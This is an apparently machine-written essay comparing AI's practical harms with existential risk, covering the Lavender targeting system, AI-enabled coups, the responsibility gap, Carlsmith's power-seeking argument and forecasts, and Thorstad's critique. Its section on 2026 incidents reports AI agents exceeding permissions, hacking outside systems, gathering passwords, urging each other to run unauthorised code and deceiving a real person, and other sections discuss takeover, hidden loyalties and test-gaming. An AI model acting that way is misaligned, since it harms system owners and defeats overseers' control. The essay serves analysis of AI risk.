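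Work on AI's practical harms and work on its existential risks seem most likely to compete for money, since a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. Richards and colleagues illustrate this with asteroids, which have caused mass extinctions, yet work on them receives little funding because governments put other problems first. Recent figures on AI grants would be more useful than analogies. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that companies have been cutting their funding for AI safety and that researchers on ethics and on safety are increasingly finding common cause. The post gives no numbers, but if the cuts are real, both groups may be losing money to the race for better models rather than to each other.

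The history of pandemic preparedness also makes it hard to blame neglect on talk of superintelligence. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation. This incentive would also hold back the resilience they recommend for AI, even if nobody talked about extinction.

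## The view that human wrongdoing is the main threat and AI its instrument

Some people who doubt that machines will take over think the danger lies with the people who use them. Richard Seymour, a radical writer whom The Nation quotes with approval, objects to treating machines as agents at all, because the purposes built into any technology are human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, call AI an amplifier of existing systemic risks. They object to recasting problems such as AI-assisted bioterrorism as ones to solve by aligning the models.

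People who take this view often fail to distinguish three claims: that every harm from AI results at least partly from human fault, that people do more harm than AI does, and that society should therefore reform people and institutions first. Each of the first two claims could be true even if the one after it is false.

Even if human fault lies behind every AI harm, those harms could still exceed all the harm people do without AI. Similarly, any nuclear war would start with somebody's decision or mistake. Guns have killed far more people than nuclear weapons since 1945, but one large nuclear exchange could reverse that in a day. Counting every harm done through AI as a harm done by people would make human wrongdoing the larger threat by definition, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

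Even if people do more harm than AI, it doesn't follow that reforming them should come first. Drivers' mistakes contribute to most car crashes, and governments have had some success in improving drivers, but seat belts and crash barriers save lives however badly people drive. Even complete totals of violence and fraud, with and without AI, wouldn't show where extra spending would do the most good. People who worry about obedient AI usually conclude that reforming humans should come first, but The Nation, which shares that worry, calls for governments to nationalise the AI companies and set up an international nonproliferation system, as well as punish war criminals.

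### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of this view that is aimed at existential risk. By human frailties they mean the limits people have because of what people are typically like. Physical frailties include limits on speed, perception and stamina. Mental ones include ignorance, bias and forgetfulness, while selfishness, recklessness and weakness of will are moral frailties. Organisations and communities have collective frailties too. Any of these can affect how people design an AI system, how they use it and how they regulate it. The argument runs as follows:

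1. AI poses an existential risk only where some human frailty is present.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. People have good reason to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever they think about existential risk.
5. If people can reduce the risk this way and have independent reason to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

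The conclusion is that there is little need to do so. "Frailty" covers much more than wrongdoing, since a controller who misses a warning at the end of a night shift may have done nothing wrong. The argument therefore supports improving shift patterns as much as improving people's morals.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always present. If several researchers, each working alone, publish sensible results that together make something dangerous possible, it is hard to say which of them showed frailty. A defender can answer that somebody combined the results carelessly, or that the researchers should have talked to one another. But if that counts as frailty, almost anything does, because every harm from technology goes back to somebody who failed to foresee or prevent it. The premise then becomes trivially true and gives no guidance about what to fix.

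The view is easier to defend if it names particular human faults instead of blaming human fault for every AI harm. OpenAI's mistakes in training and testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, are of familiar kinds with known remedies. The claim that most of the danger comes through such mistakes is informative and could be false. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because the rest of the danger would still need study.

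Identifying a cause of harm also doesn't show that removing it is a practical remedy. Oxygen is necessary for every house fire, but nobody protects houses by removing it. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people's physical and mental limits prevent them from adequately monitoring an AI as generally capable as a human. They add that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. If poor judgement about AI is one of the human frailties to be corrected, it isn't obvious who could correct it in time.

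Their objection to the last premise is more practical. People have to know which frailties are relevant before they can reduce them, and finding out may require studying extreme scenarios, which is unnecessary according to the argument. The best reply is that many reforms are worth making in almost any scenario. Secure computers, honest testing and protection for whistleblowers would help against a fraud ring, a careless company or an escaping AI.

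That reply covers a lot of useful work, but some human weaknesses show up only when people think through the extreme case. Ordinary product testing, for example, doesn't account for a deceptive system. And if superintelligence is possible, which the frailty argument doesn't rule out, people may get only one chance to respond correctly, so they couldn't learn by trial and error which weaknesses mattered, as they did with cars. The argument therefore gives good reason to work on human failings, but hardly any reason to neglect takeover scenarios.

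### Lavender and the AI that obeys

The reported use of the Lavender system in Gaza is a useful test of the view, because nobody claims that the system disobeyed anyone. In *Lavender*, Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to The Conversation, his account relied on six unnamed sources. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Longreads (2024) reprints a passage in which one source says that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". He would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, a check that could not show whether a man had been wrongly marked as a militant.

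Fortune (2024) gives the system's reported accuracy as 90 per cent, though it had not verified the sources' accounts. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the army combined the list with a very permissive bombing policy and with "Where's Daddy?", a system that tracked people to their homes.

The bombing policy was a human decision, and an army can adopt such a policy without AI. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, repeats the reporters' claim that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also had a fixed cut-off for civilian deaths, although Western militaries tolerated far fewer.

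The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute most of this account. In a reply to the Guardian, they described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. They said their directives required analysts to examine each target independently and their procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. They rejected outright the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

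Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI commentary, concedes that nobody outside the IDF can settle the facts without access to its systems. But he doubts that analysts examined every target thoroughly, because the IDF struck so many. That inference seems fair, and a rule requiring analysts to do so is weak evidence that they did. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that this could lead Israeli forces to break the rule requiring them to distinguish between military targets and civilians.

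The IDF and the reporters nevertheless agree that the IDF's analysts and commanders made the decisions, though the reporters accuse them of deciding in seconds. Sylvia concludes that any failures of accuracy "must be blamed solely on human choices". So far, the case supports the view that AI is an instrument of human wrongdoing.

AI may still have made a large difference. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that AI targeting systems serve to expand the list of targets, not to refine it. One intelligence officer told the reporters that the machine "made it easier" to carry out many strikes. Abraham also describes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who wanted a machine to remove the human bottleneck in finding and approving new targets.

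At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour each, the same officer would need nearly 20 years. The time people needed for this work limited any army that wanted to select thousands of individuals, though not one willing to bomb a city indiscriminately. If the reporting is right, AI largely removed that limit.

### When large wrongs needed many people

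The need for many people's labour slowed large wrongs down, and it also gave those people a chance to refuse. Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, suggests that people often don't take that chance. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, she saw an ordinary man who had done evil by following instructions without question, and she called this the banality of evil. Later historians have argued that Eichmann was a convinced Nazi who played the dull clerk in court. Either way, he needed the cooperation of railwaymen, policemen and clerks across Europe, and he mostly got it. Refusal was an unreliable check, but it saved thousands of people in Denmark. Arendt described how open resistance there unsettled even the German officials stationed in the country, and most of the country's Jews escaped to Sweden.

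Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) applies Arendt to AI differently. It warns that people may defer to machines that sound confident, as Eichmann deferred to his superiors, and that organisations may use AI for plausible deniability, as some businesses use consultants. It says that AI developers are not doing anything comparable to what Eichmann did. People who obey too readily can still change their minds, but once software carries out the order itself, there may be nobody left in a position to refuse.

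Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme case of this problem in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, beginning with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters normally need some soldiers to act and many more to stand aside. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

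Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways plotters could escape this dependence by using advanced AI that does what they want. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass security tests and act on those loyalties after an army deployed them. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until they were strong enough to seize power.

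In a simple model, the more people a plot needs, the less likely they are all to comply. If it needs *n* people, and each independently refuses with probability *p*, they all comply with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, five people all comply about 95 per cent of the time, but 500 people do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since one soldier's refusal may encourage others and fear may silence them all. Plotters can also replace a few people who refuse. But copies of one AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way, so whoever trained the model would have decided in advance whether the whole force obeyed.

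As a remedy, Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful ones among several institutions. An AI system that reliably refuses could be a better check on a coup than a conscript who may be too frightened to disobey. But whoever controls the training also controls what the system refuses. Commanders also can't fully control a system that is able to refuse them, which will trouble anyone who fears misaligned AI. Someone plotting a coup would have a similar problem, because he would have to trust machines that no human force could restrain for him.

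All of this is a forecast. Nobody has staged such a coup, and armies still need people to drive, fly, load and repair things. Evidence that institutions adopt technology slowly is some reason to expect that need to last for a while, although wars tend to speed up adoption. Still, people who reject the takeover scenario because they think AI will stay obedient can't reject this one for that reason, since it depends on AI being obedient.

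### Who answers for the harm

When people fail to prevent a wrong, they can still hold someone responsible afterwards. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would make this harder too. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does, which seems fair as long as they can predict its behaviour. If the machine learns, neither may be able to predict it, so blaming them seems unfair, and there is no obvious person to blame instead. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, but argued that keeping them would leave a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects this with the more general difficulty that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible for a failure.

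The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggested, because people can be at fault for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. If officers knew that about one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, they would have known that approving names in seconds would kill people who were not militants, even if they couldn't have known which names were wrong.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, consider liability for damage as well as moral responsibility. Liability can extend further, since a legal system can make someone pay without proof of fault, as many do with the owners of dangerous animals. But compensation meets only part of a victim's complaint because, in Strawson's terms, a payment from an insurer gives the victim nobody to resent.

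Matthias later described the problem in more political terms, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, somebody is often to blame, and the difficulty is holding them accountable.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it can similarly absorb the blame for behaviour they had little control over. This protects the technology, and often the people who designed and managed it.

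One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects to explanations that leave out everyone else.

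She saw a similar risk after a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so the driver was at least partly to blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

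An intelligence officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could easily end up in the same position. IDF directives require analysts to verify targets, so if the reporting is right, blame for a wrongful strike could fall on an officer whose superiors had in practice excused him from checking. His superiors might instead blame the software. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this "moral outsourcing", and Carnegie Council quotes her remark that nobody would talk about a racist toaster.

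AI can damage moral order even if no machine ever does wrong. People keep to shared norms partly because they expect to answer for breaking them. If the victims of automated decisions keep finding that the developer couldn't have foreseen the result, the operator only approved it and the manager trusted the software, they will have less reason to complain, and anyone planning a wrong will have more reason to carry it out through a machine. But large organisations made the same sort of excuse long before AI, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Only the harm that AI adds to this problem can be attributed to it, and nobody seems to have measured that.

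Software could even make it easier to assign responsibility for wrongdoing, because it can record who approved what and when. A log showing that an officer authorised a strike after 20 seconds would be better evidence than most witness testimony. The Nation calls for punishing those who use AI to commit war crimes, but a prosecutor would first have to obtain the log, and armies rarely give such records to outsiders.

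## The view that losing control of AI is the greater threat

People who rank loss of control as the greater threat fear that AI could leave nobody able to bring a case against a wrongdoer, whereas a prosecutor who obtains the log of a wrongful strike can do so because the courts and police still function. They can accept that fraud and weapons under human control do serious harm today, but they think the chance of losing control of AI is too high to ignore.

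Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a version of the argument that both supporters and critics still use. His version doesn't depend on AI improving overnight or on a single system dominating the world, so the objection that many AI systems will compete with one another is weaker against it.

### From a faulty goal to a takeover

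The argument starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a measurable substitute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the larger argument but accepts that this problem occurs. In one of his examples, the developers rewarded the wrong thing. An agent earned rewards for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned the wrong lesson from a reasonable reward. It learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

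A faulty goal is much more dangerous if pursuing it gives an AI system reason to seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means are useful for almost any goal, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. A system can usually do more if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goals, and if it has more money, computing power and technology. The thesis doesn't assume that AI hates people or has a survival instinct. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would still prove more of them if nobody switched it off.

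Carlsmith gives an example of systems learning to value resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place, and later to take away the ramps that the seekers used to get in. But he doesn't think that every faulty goal makes a system seek power. A system running an electricity grid might wrongly send the whole supply to one of two towns during a storm, yet do nothing to stop engineers from correcting it. Such a failure could be very harmful without threatening humanity.

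Most people don't seem especially hungry for power, which seems to count against the thesis that advanced AI systems would seek it. Carlsmith replies that gaining power usually takes people too much effort. Few will give up decades to build a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the road for a billion-dollar cheque. A far more capable AI system might gain power with similarly little effort. He accepts that training could teach systems not to look for power, but they would then have to keep overlooking something they understood and would benefit from.

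People who hold this view also have to explain how a dangerous AI system would come to be released, since nobody would knowingly release one that was plainly out of control. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, who will design vaccines and help win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Somebody would use them during the next pandemic despite the risk, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it. A useful AI system would create the same pressure. If it could plan far enough ahead, it might also behave well in tests so that its developers would release it.

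Competition adds to the danger, because a company that spends another year on testing may lose its lead, while the whole world shares the risk if the company skips that testing. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first without abandoning safety, probably because regulation and lawsuits punish neglect. Whether AI companies will face similar penalties is an empirical question.

The last step is that people might not be able to undo the failure. Carlsmith expects people to contain many early failures and to react strongly to a frightening one, as some countries did when they cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But these responses could fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures, or if safer systems were so much weaker or more expensive that careless developers stayed ahead. A system might also behave well for years after its release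 and seek power only once it expected to succeed.

### Why its holders call it a different kind of threat

Societies have recovered from wars, famines and bank failures because enough people and institutions survived to rebuild. Carlsmith compares a loss of control to a nuclear meltdown, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up. Unlike contamination, a power-seeking AI system would try to spread and to outwit the people containing it. It might copy itself, pay or blackmail people to help it, or weaken the governments that could act against it. People who hold this view see a loss of control as more than a very large accident because it would also damage society's ability to recover.

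If everyone died, there would be no society left to repair. But Carlsmith's catastrophe is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all people, and some of them might survive it. They would be in much the same position as the subjects of a permanent tyranny, perhaps with some order left but no say in it. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people must always rule over AI, and he thinks that sharing power with it might eventually be right. His objection is to systems that impose this before people have understood and chosen it. (People might also lose influence gradually, without any system trying to take it, but that is a different route.)

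The argument that this harm is different in kind doesn't show how likely it is, so a critic could accept it and still think the probability too small to make loss of control the greater threat today. That judgment also depends on how one should use a disputed probability, but the first question is where the estimates come from.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The systems must also make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for them. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them:

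0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is the source of his well-known estimate of about 5 per cent. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to assess the same premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The last column below shows what his 5.1 per cent becomes if only one of his six figures is replaced with the superforecasters' figure.

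| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's product with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
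| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The result is proportional to the probability of each premise. Someone who thinks it twice as likely as Carlsmith does that safe systems are hard to get right, and so raises the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent, gets a result of about 10 per cent. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged also gives about 10 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises give results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, but he did not change his figures for the individual premises.

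The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology and much less worried about what would follow. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. They apparently thought that dangerous systems that look attractive were fairly likely, but that people would deal with them before the damage became permanent. So most of the disagreement is about how well society would respond. Part of it is also moral, because the sixth premise concerns whether a permanent loss of power would ruin humanity's future, which forecasting skill can't settle.

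Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2 per cent, but their median for the whole chain was 1 per cent. The two figures can differ because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. A long chain can also lower an estimate, because people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain and may forget that the fifth step would look more likely than it does now if the first four had happened.

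Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Carlsmith's estimate partly on these grounds. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agreed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5 per cent but called that number much too low. He thinks it may be more natural to see many separate ways to fail than a single sequence in which every step must happen. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for this. But forecasting the conclusion directly only hides the steps, and some disasters do need several things to go wrong.

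### Does seeking power mean seeking all of it?

Thorstad's paper of June 2026 attacks the support for the third and fourth premises. He separates three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" can cover:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue some power.
- Many are likely to pursue so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

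The first claim is nearly true by definition. Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's conclusion needs the third, and that the first doesn't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with some faulty goals could also have other goals that restrained it. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would technically be misaligned, but that would be no reason to expect it to overthrow humanity.

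He also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to derive power-seeking from very few assumptions. Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three other states. If the four states have different values and each is equally likely to be the best, the best one will be reachable from the room three times out of four. Most ways of assigning the values therefore give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

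In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a clever agent would see that the states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the theorem alone to predict how trained systems will behave, because their values aren't set at random.

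Thorstad's reply to the informal argument is less complete. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models interpret such instructions better than the agent with the bucket did. But a system can correctly identify what people want without acting on it, and an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it is stuck on a long task.

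Thorstad may also be asking Carlsmith to prove more than his argument needs. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems, so it could hold even if each took only a limited amount of power and none aimed to rule anyone. A premise can also be true even if the argument for it fails. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to halve the probabilities of both the third and fourth premises, Carlsmith's calculation would still give about 1.3 per cent. Thorstad's paper gives good reason to lower the estimate, and to distrust anyone who treats a takeover as the natural result of intelligence, but he doesn't claim that the risk is zero.

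### The incidents of 2026

When Carlsmith listed possible signs of power-seeking in 2021, he included breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. OpenAI's agents did all three in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test they were taking. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and went looking for answers on other companies' systems. Some already had the right answer but believed, after reading about the test online, that they also had to prove how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this proof, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

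Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might help the group. This is a real, if limited, case of instrumental convergence, since the test rewarded them for answers, not passwords. Their written reasoning is also relevant to Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. One agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

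The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI (2026) ran a hacking challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they didn't escape from anything. But according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), one sequence was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to.

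More cases came to light after Anthropic's break-outs that summer. About two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI reported six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regard it as the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. He writes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers said better security alone wouldn't prevent a repeat.

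Others see ordinary failures of containment. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent hadn't gone rogue, because it cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI also missed chances to stop the attack. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how important those findings were. They rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed.

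The two readings conflict less than they seem to. An agent that cheats to do what someone asked is what the argument's first step predicts. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security. But a loss of control also requires that people can no longer stop the systems. OpenAI did stop them, though only after they had spent most of another week breaking into OpenAI's own research network.

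The incidents are evidence for Carlsmith's claims that useful systems can be hard to align and will sometimes seek access that nobody meant them to have. They are much weaker evidence for his fifth premise, because no agent came close to doing a trillion dollars of damage or resisting a determined effort to shut it down. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is also not a rate for everyday use, since the safeguards were off and the task was hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI itself asked for "caution and nuance".

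Outsiders have also examined only part of the OpenAI case. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The explanation of how the behaviour arose in training therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

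### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates that people quote against one another often cover different outcomes, periods or conditions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate is for an existential catastrophe, which people could survive, caused by power-seeking AI by 2070. The superforecasters who gave that outcome a 1 per cent chance in May 2023 also gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if AI with general human-level abilities arrives by 2070, which they thought only 40 per cent likely.

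Even small changes in wording can affect researchers' estimates of the risk. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The result suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled probability to report, although no individual contradicted themselves, since the two groups were different people.

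Forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent. Participants had months to persuade one another but mostly didn't. One participant, replying to Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said that their group hardly argued at all, so the failure to agree may be weaker evidence than it seems.

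The experts know more about AI, but people who expect it to be dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. Carlsmith says this of himself, and notes that his friends and colleagues are unusually worried too. Superforecasters are less subject to this selection effect, but they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts for 2070 or 2100. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing theirs, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much.

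All of these surveys and tournaments predate the summer of 2026. The incidents since then should probably raise anyone's estimate of how likely AI agents are to seek access they shouldn't have. But the superforecasters already thought dangerous systems fairly likely, and their low figure depended on people correcting the problem in time. Evidence about how companies and governments respond to the warnings would therefore narrow the gap more than another escape from a test would.

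## The view that practical harms can add up to a catastrophe

A third group thinks AI's practical harms could damage people's ability to correct dangerous systems in time, an ability the superforecasters were counting on. Fraud, propaganda and mass unemployment might weaken the courts, news media and governments that people would need if something worse happened. On this view, practical and existential threats are only partly separate, because enough practical harm could end in an existential catastrophe.

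People can hold this view without believing in superintelligence or a sudden takeover. But they have to explain how harms a society could survive one at a time could together do damage it can't repair.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed sets off a permanent collapse. Toby Ord had defined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". Kasirzadeh keeps his idea of the outcome but allows a combination of events to cause it. She compares the process to climate change,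 in which no single emission matters much.

Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. When one power station fails, for example, the others must carry its load, and some may fail too. Effects can also feed back on their causes. If a government increases surveillance and citizens resist, it may respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions get weaker with each round.

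Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, criminals routinely break into household devices, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

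This is a thought experiment, and she doesn't give it a probability. Its final shock is also large, which weakens it as an example. Losing power on three continents at once would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. The accumulated harms made the difference if a society with good institutions would have restored power and kept order, but if that society would have collapsed too, the cyberattack was closer to a decisive event.

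### How harms can make one another worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, published a few months before ChatGPT came out. They argue that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor, Ord's term for something that might not destroy humanity's prospects itself but makes it more likely that something else will, or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the fighting, but the countries involved might use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

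They trace several routes from the AI of that time to dangers that people already knew about:

- Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers, and could tempt developers to neglect safety as their systems become more advanced.
- Algorithms that promote angry or false posts could make people less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic, or to agree on what to do about climate change.
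- AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

For asteroids and volcanoes they found no such route, apart from the general damage to governments' ability to deal with anything.

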